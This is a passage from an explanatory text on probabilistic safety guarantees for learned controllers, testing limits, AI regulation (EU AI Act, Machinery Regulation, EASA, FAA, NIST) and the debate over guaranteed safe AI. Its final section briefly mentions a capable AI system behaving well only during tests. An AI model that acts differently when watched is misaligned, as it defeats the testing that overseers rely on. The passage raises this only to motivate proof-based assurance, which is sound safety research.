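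## Probabilistic guarantees and what testing can show

The safety proofs so far assume a firm limit on the disturbance, such as |w| ≤ 0.1. Wind and sensor noise often have no clear limit, so engineers model them with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, in which large values are rare but always possible. If w in the running example is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, then |w| exceeds 0.1 in about one step in three, and the earlier proof no longer applies.

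A better controller cannot restore the proof that the state stays within |x| ≤ 4.5. Even the ideal command leaves the next state equal to the disturbance w, which falls outside that range with a probability p that is negligible in practice (less than 10⁻⁴⁴¹) but not zero. The chance of staying inside for N steps is at most (1 − p)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that a state under unbounded random disturbances eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1.

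Stronger noise can make failure likely within a few steps. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give the example x[k+1] = u[k] + w[k], where w has a standard deviation of 1 and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best command, the state has at least a 30% chance of leaving this range at each step, so the chance of staying within it for ten steps is below 3%.

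### The probability of leaving within a stated time

Engineers therefore replace "never leaves S" with a limit on the probability that the state leaves S within N steps. A stochastic barrier function B gives such a limit without simulating any runs. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, require that B is never negative, that B is at least 1 outside S, and that at every state x in S

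E[ B(x[k+1]) given x[k] = x ] ≤ B(x) + β

In words, B rises by at most β per step on average. It follows that

probability of leaving S within N steps ≤ B(x[0]) + βN

To see why, suppose each run stops when it leaves S or reaches step N. The average of B at that moment is at most B(x[0]) + βN. B is at least 1 for every run that left S and at least zero for the rest, so the share of runs that left cannot exceed this average.

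For the running example, we can use B(x) = (x/4.5)². Inside |x| ≤ 4.5, the trained controller never increases |x| by itself, so only the noise can raise the average of x², by at most its variance of 0.01 per step. This gives β = 0.01/4.5² ≈ 0.0005. From x = 0, the probability of leaving this range within 100 steps is at most 5%, but after about 2,000 steps the bound exceeds 1 and no longer provides any information.

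The true probability is far smaller. With B(x) = (x/4.5)⁴, β falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the 100-step bound falls to less than 0.01%. Santoyo and colleagues also find that polynomials of higher degree tend to give tighter bounds but require more computation. Cosner and colleagues get tighter bounds in many cases by using the variance of the barrier function and the size of its largest unexpected drop, but their method requires a limit on that drop, and there is no such limit under Gaussian noise.

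### Three weaker meanings of "safe"

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run breaks a constraint at any step:

P( g(x[k], u[k]) > 0 for some k ≤ N ) ≤ δ

Reinforcement learning more often uses a constrained Markov decision process. The designer assigns a cost c to each unsafe step and limits the average total:

E[ c[0] + γc[1] + γ²c[2] + … ] ≤ d

A third approach limits the average cost of the worst runs. If C is the total cost of a run and F⁻¹(q) is the cost that a fraction q of runs do not exceed, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is

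CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(q) dq, from q = 1 − α to 1

With α = 0.1, this is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs.

Suppose controller A causes 10 units of damage in 1% of runs, and controller B causes 1 unit of damage in 10% of runs. Neither causes any other damage.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any damage | 1% | 10% |
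| Average damage in the worst 1% of runs | 10 | 1 |
| Average damage in the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same expected cost, so a limit on expected cost does not separate them. A chance constraint favours A, and CVaR over the worst 1% favours B. If damage of 10 means a death and damage of 1 means a dented bumper, most people would choose B, but CVaR over the worst 10% is the same for both. The designer therefore has to choose α according to how rare the accidents that matter are.

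The measures are related. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

P(any unsafe step in a run) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps in the run]

so a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps also guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain one. This works only if every step counts in full. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an unsafe step at k = 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a controller could meet the limit of 0.01 while breaking the constraint at that step in every run.

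Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how standard algorithms behave in their worst runs. They trained controllers on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run and tested each for 100 runs. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of runs cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit on average. Only one combination had an average cost within the limit, at 19, and its worst tenth still averaged 139. The other eight exceeded the limit on average too, so the use of average cost as the measure explains only part of the problem.

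Under stricter constraints, controllers navigating among many hazards stopped doing the task before their worst runs became safe. On two simulated running and hopping tasks, however, even ordinary methods succeeded when trained with a lower cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether a controller can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful.

Designers can also train a controller on a chance constraint directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with high probability, any violation of the constraint during training stays below a limit set by the bias of the estimates and the number of simulated runs per update. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the version they used does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.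 The required number of runs grows with the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, if each entry of the gradient estimate can be as large as 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 at 99% confidence requires about four billion runs per update.

### Guarantees from samples

Barrier bounds require some knowledge of the noise distribution. The scenario approach needs only samples from it. The engineer chooses a design that works for all N recorded samples, and a theorem limits the probability that it fails on a new one. If the design has n adjustable numbers and the constraints are convex in them, the failure probability is at most δ with confidence 1 − β, provided that

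Σ C(N, i) δⁱ(1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With one adjustable number, this reduces to (1 − δ)^N ≤ β.

Suppose an engineer records 299 disturbances in the running example, and the largest has size 0.3. The engineer sets the assumed bound on w, the only adjustable number, to 0.3. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05, the next disturbance exceeds 0.3 with probability at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The corresponding safe set is |x| ≤ 3.5.

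A 1% risk at each step adds up to a large risk over a long run. Recording the largest disturbance in each of 299 whole runs is better, because the 1% then applies to a whole run. With runs of 100 steps, the largest recorded value would typically be about 0.42, and the safe set would shrink to |x| ≤ 2.9.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction. Suppose a network estimates the state from a camera image. The engineer measures its error on k test images, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

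p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The next error is then no larger than the pth smallest error with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 images and δ = 0.05, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4, the true state lies within 0.4 of the next estimate with probability at least 95%. For δ = 0.01, fewer than 99 images give no finite margin.

This 95% is an average over both possible sets of test images and new images. With 99 images, about one set in 20 produces a margin that covers less than 91% of new cases. The scenario approach uses a separate parameter, β, to account for the chance of drawing such a set. The 95% is also an average over conditions, so the margin could hold almost always by day but fail often at night.

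The scenario approach and conformal prediction both assume that the test data resemble the data in use. The scenario approach needs independent samples from the same distribution, and conformal prediction needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Feedback can break these assumptions, because a new controller takes the plant to different states, where the camera records different images.

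The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that calibration needs relatively little data, but that the data must match conditions in use as closely as possible. For detecting unfamiliar objects, it concluded that nobody can check before deployment whether the data match. The report also describes a learned controller for racing drones that beat a human champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

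### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. It passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. If this is below 5%, such a clean record would be surprising, so the engineer can rule out that value of p at 95% confidence. The values that remain satisfy

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. A hundred failure-free trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

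Showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours of testing. Running continuously, one unit would need 342,000 years and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers retrain the network, the count strictly has to start again, unless they can show that the change does not affect safety.

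Small experiments support only weak claims about failure rates. The barrier-function filter that flew on the X-62A passed all 14 of its test points, which by itself is consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. These flights were harder than typical ones, but 14 trials are too few to rule out rare failures. Mestres, Werner and colleagues tested a probabilistic filter on a four-legged robot crossing a slippery, sloping course. It succeeded in four of five runs, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 66%.

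Simulation makes it practical to run billions of trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator and doesn't account for failures caused by anything the simulator leaves out.

### Machine-learning error rates and safety targets

The National Academies contrast 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly required of safety-critical systems. Their committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Committee member Thomas Dietterich explains that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

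The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and measures labelling errors on single images. A vehicle sees the same object in many frames, and not every wrong label is dangerous. But even a thousandfold improvement would leave an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The committee's answer is to build a system that is safer than its parts, for instance by adding radar and lidar to a camera. If each sensor missed an object 3% of the time and the misses were independent, six sensors would be enough to bring the system's miss rate below 10⁻⁹. However, if one miss in a thousand has a cause that affects all the sensors, such as heavy snow, the system still misses 3 objects in 100,000 however many sensors it has. Relying on redundancy therefore requires evidence that the sensors fail independently, which is hard to obtain.

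### Operating records

Self-driving cars provide the largest public record of how learned systems operate around people. According to the National Academies, companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes involving self-driving vehicles since 2021, when the US road-safety regulator began requiring reports of all such crashes. In the best-known earlier case, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its vision system failed to identify her correctly.

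Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Three thousand crashes in 100 million miles would be one every 33,000 miles, but in a billion miles they would be one every 330,000. A fair comparison with human drivers also needs similar roads and weather, and the same rule for which crashes to count, since people do not report every minor bump.

Deaths are a clearer measure, but they are much rarer. US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Unlike three billion hours, this distance is achievable for a large fleet, but the software may change many times along the way.

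### Which evidence to rely on

The main argument for worst-case proofs is that they cover sequences of events that no test has produced, and that engineers can complete them before anyone is at risk. Cosner and colleagues object that these proofs guard against adversarial disturbances, which are rare, and so make controllers too cautious. The National Academies' committee notes that such proofs cannot be applied to large vision networks.

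Probabilistic bounds deal better with rare large disturbances, because stronger noise raises the computed risk gradually instead of voiding the theorem. Their weakness is that failures come from the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. Suppose w looks Gaussian, but one step in a million brings a gust of size 6. A record of 10,000 steps would probably contain no such gust, yet gusts alone would push the system out of its safe set about once in a million steps. A probability model also gives no protection against an attacker, who can choose the worst disturbance.

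Evidence from operation requires no model, and it includes faults and situations that nobody thought to list. But people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a good record in one city may not predict performance in another.

A worst-case proof can make operating data more useful. With the trained controller, the set |x| ≤ 1.42 is invariant as long as no disturbance exceeds 0.71, so the engineer can measure how often disturbances exceed 0.71 instead of waiting for the system to fail. These measurements can begin before the controller exists. They also remain valid after retraining if the same proof holds for the new controller, because they describe the environment and not the network. The 3/N rule still requires independent trials, and gusts cluster in storms, so the engineer should count storms instead of time steps.

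## What standards and law ask for, and what the formal definitions leave out

Regulators of conventional aircraft already use some of the mathematics in the preceding sections. US aviation regulations include stability margins, and the X-29 flew under an exemption because its phase margin fell short of a military specification. The newer AI rules discussed here are all less specific. They state goals in ordinary language and mostly leave the developer to choose the property, the disturbances and faults under which it must hold, and the evidence for it.

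### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The technical requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and systems that are "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It lists redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A Simplex architecture or a spare actuator would fit this description.

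The wording is closest to fault tolerance, but it does not list the faults or name the property that must survive them. No single trajectory could refute the claim that a system is "as resilient as possible". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the article for giving no parameters, metrics or thresholds. It argues that anyone assessing robustness must specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", which correspond to the property and the uncertainty set in control theory. However, it takes the property to be predictive performance, such as accuracy, and a network can keep its accuracy on test data while the control loop around it becomes unstable.

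Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Tamponi and colleagues found only one international robustness standard that the EU had adopted, and it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that requires a controller to tolerate unlimited uncertainty, which is impossible with a finite actuator. Tamponi and colleagues propose separate standards for each field of use, which would identify the relevant perturbations.

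Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. This meaning is narrower than the one in control engineering, where every output of a feedback system influences later inputs. The nearest equivalent in adaptive control to the Act's feedback loops is parameter drift.

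*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article and classifies six as addressing AI-specific risks, one as a process duty and one as a documentation duty. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checking resilience with stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberate fault injection. A developer could also submit a proof, but the article does not require one.

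These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

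The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A safety filter meets the first condition. A learned controller that only automates a task does not, but it still qualifies if its failure could hurt someone.

### The Machinery Regulation

Under the Omnibus, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Factory robots instead come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The European Commission must add requirements that match the AI Act's to that regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act, as the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744,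 Articles 2 and 3* explains.

The regulation's existing text has a rough counterpart for each of the four properties.

| Property | Wording in the Machinery Regulation | Nearest formal statement | What the manufacturer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | A stopped part must not drift in a way that presents a risk | An ultimate bound around the stopping position | How much drift is harmless |
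| Safety | No actions "beyond its defined task and movement space" | Every trajectory stays inside a given set | The task and the space |
| Robustness | Control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences" | The property holds for every disturbance in W | Which influences to include |
| Fault tolerance | A control-system fault "shall not lead to hazardous situations" | Fail-safe operation for every fault in F | Which faults to include |

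The regulation also uses the word "stability", but there it means that a machine does not tip over.

The rule on movement space is the closest to a formal definition. For a robot arm, an engineer can write the space as a set of positions and prove that the arm never leaves it. The rule on faults is harder to satisfy literally, because it would cover even the simultaneous failure of the controller and every brake. Other provisions limit the duties to the conditions the manufacturer foresees and to "foreseeable abnormal situations", and where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, they require the manufacturer to come as close as possible. So in practice, the manufacturer's risk assessment determines both W and F.

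The regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. Projection is one way to comply, because the proof covers every gain that projection allows. The risk assessment must also include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and extend the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026), an account of the agency's work prepared for a September conference, lists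 the first proposal and a draft guidance paper from June, but no second proposal.

The agency expects evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". The applicant proposes this domain, which has the same role as the sets X₀ and W in a theorem. The evidence includes robustness testing, checks on the training data and monitoring in service. A proof could be part of this evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standards, allows formal proofs to replace some tests.

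In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a regulation. It acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which is difficult when the behaviour comes from training. For now, existing rules apply, and they require any aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard.

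The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI and calls for different assurance methods for each. The agency warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. For learned AI, the developer must consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life. Unmanned Airspace reports that, under the roadmap, the need to assure each new version also limits how often developers can update a system. Proofs limit updates in the same way, since each retrained network needs a new proof.

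A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the more detailed standard that applicants are likely to use, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate paper on how the standard applies to reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition may offer little specific help with controllers trained that way. A frozen network controller can be deterministic, computing the same command whenever it receives the same measurements, although the committee's statement of scope describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

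### Functional safety and NIST

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent accidents, such as an emergency brake. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI. In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence*, a technical report better known as TR 5469. It describes risk factors and methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned controller behind a safety filter is an example of the second use.

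TR 5469 is informative, so it contains no requirements for a developer to meet. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering the same three uses, with requirements on properties, processes and architectures. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven groups of characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. It treats robustness as part of being valid and reliable, and doesn't list stability separately. Its description of resilience comes close to fault tolerance, since a resilient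 system keeps its functions under internal and external change, or degrades safely when necessary.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Who chooses the uncertainty and fault sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical goals, without thresholds | Developer, until standards appear |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outcomes, supported by a risk assessment | Manufacturer, within what is foreseeable |
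| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Process and test evidence | Applicant, subject to EASA's review |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Existing safety assessments until new methods exist | Developer |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | An assured development process | Not final |
| TR 5469 | Published, guidance only | Nothing binding | Developer |
| TS 22440 | In development | Requirements on properties, processes and architectures | Not final |
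| NIST framework | Published, voluntary | Risk management | Organisation that uses it |

### Joining a proof to evidence

The rules rarely specify the assumptions behind a proof, so a developer who relies on one has to justify them separately in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence, such as a proof or test results. Offshore oil operators in Britain have had to submit such cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire.

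The fragment below is for the running example with its trained controller. It uses wider limits than the original model, to allow for errors in the growth factor and the disturbance bound.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From any start with \|x\| ≤ 3, the state never breaks the constraint \|x\| ≤ 6 |
| Proof | The set \|x\| ≤ 3 is invariant, because the largest possible next state is 1.25 × 3 − 1 + 0.2 = 2.95 |
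| Assumptions | The growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.2 in size |
| Evidence | Rig tests of the growth factor, and 299 independent recorded runs without a larger disturbance |
| Monitor | Raise an alarm if the next state differs from 1.2x + u by more than 0.2 + 0.05\|x\| |

The proof is exact, but it relies on a disturbance bound supported by statistical evidence. That evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that the disturbance exceeds 0.2 in at most 1% of runs. Even if the other assumptions are certain, the case therefore supports only the claim that at least 99% of runs are safe. A stronger theorem would not improve this figure, but 30,000 runs with no disturbance above 0.2 would reduce the 1% to about 0.01%. A complete case would also need evidence about the sensor and the actuator, and a check that the installed network is the one the verifier analysed.

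The monitor can reveal that the evidence was misleading, because an alarm proves that at least one assumption is false. The design also leaves some time to respond. From x = 3, a single gust of 0.45 leaves the state no higher than 3.2, and the controller can hold it there if later disturbances stay within 0.2. Ullrich and colleagues also include validating assumptions and analysing the system online in their approach, which they relate to the AI Act's requirement for risk management throughout a system's life.

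An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A proof can encourage the same complacency if reviewers check the theorem more carefully than its assumptions.

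### The specification gap

Even a sound proof with true assumptions covers only the constraint that someone wrote down. The control engineers' vocabulary that defines "fault" and "failure" defines safety as the ability of a system not to endanger people, equipment or the environment. The formal definition instead requires that g(x, u) ≤ 0. The specification gap is the difference between these two definitions.

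A Lufthansa accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how a system can correctly follow an incomplete specification. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain. Its ground spoilers, panels that press the aircraft onto the runway, must not open in flight, so the software opened them only if each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust worked only if the weight condition was met.

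The crew expected a crosswind and touched down on the right wheels first. The left wheels followed about nine seconds later. During those seconds, the right wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so the software treated the aircraft as airborne. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died. Investigators also faulted the crew's decisions.

The software kept the spoilers closed in flight, as required. But the specification did not ensure that they would open promptly after every touchdown, because its test for whether the aircraft was on the ground could fail during a real landing. A verifier would have found no violation. Engineers could have found the problem by asking which landings would fail the test, which requires knowledge of aircraft and weather more than of logic.

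Even a well-understood constraint is hard to write formally when the controller relies on a camera. For an emergency braking system, "stay at least two metres from every pedestrian" is a simple inequality if the state includes each pedestrian's position. But the controller receives pixels, so the proof has to connect the image to those positions. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network to recognise one.

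Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the network's correct output. A misclassified image then matters only if it can lead to a collision. This makes the requirement precise, but the proof still needs a model of the images the camera can produce.

The Uber test vehicle in the fatal 2018 crash had both kinds of problem. US investigators found that its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path correctly. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Even a valid proof that the car brakes for everything it classifies as a pedestrian might not have prevented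 this death.

### Demands outside the four properties

Some requirements for trustworthy AI do not concern the motion of a plant. The AI Act has separate articles on transparency and human oversight, and EASA asks for explanations suited to each user and situation. A stability proof does not help a pilot understand why an aircraft is turning. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, timely alerts and a workable way to take over. Control theory can describe part of this. For example, the filter on the X-62A had a number that measured how much control the pilot kept. But finding out whether a tired pilot would notice an alert requires experiments with people.

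Security overlaps more with the four properties. A proof that the loop tolerates any sensor error within a bound also covers readings an attacker falsifies within that bound. A proof about the finished controller still holds if an attacker poisoned the training data, because it covers the network's actual behaviour, however the network learned it. But the proof does not cover an attacker who replaces the controller's software after verification or steals confidential data. Article 15 requires protection against all these attacks.

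### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method from control systems to AI in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The framework has the same structure as Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P, and Wing is a co-author of the paper.

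The argument for the proposal starts from the limits of testing, which are more serious for a very capable system because it might behave well only during tests. The approach does not require certainty, since the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

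Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, for instance, a verifier would need a model of how it affects the human body. The verifier would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, and this data is often impossible to collect.

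Ammann (2025), a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are explicitly relative to a world model. The model can be conservative rather than complete, covering every behaviour that the engineers cannot rule out, as an uncertainty set does in robust control. Advocates also suggest comparing the model with observations during operation and switching to a simpler controller if the two do not match, as in a Simplex architecture.

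However, a conservative model can make the guarantee impossible to obtain. In the running example, if the engineer allows for disturbances of up to 0.9, no controller can keep the state in any bounded set. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, a model that includes every reaction that can't be ruled out might permit no useful action. Switching to a backup also assumes that a safe fallback exists and that the system detects the error in time.

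Verified software provides some evidence that proofs work where they apply, and that failures can come from the assumptions around them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs were in specifications, verification tools and the code that connected the verified parts to the rest of the computer. The assumptions in these systems were about computers, whose behaviour is far easier to describe than that of a street or a human body.

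Both sides agree that a proof is only as reliable as its model, so they mainly disagree about how much of the world people can model well enough. Advocates expect AI to write much of the models, specifications and proofs. This argument is strong for proofs, because a small, trusted program can check a proof even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. No such program can check whether a model matches the world or whether a specification includes every harm that people care about. For an aircraft or a robot arm, engineers can compare the model with measurements and write many of the important constraints as limits on position, speed or force. For a general-purpose AI system, there is no agreed list of quantities to measure.
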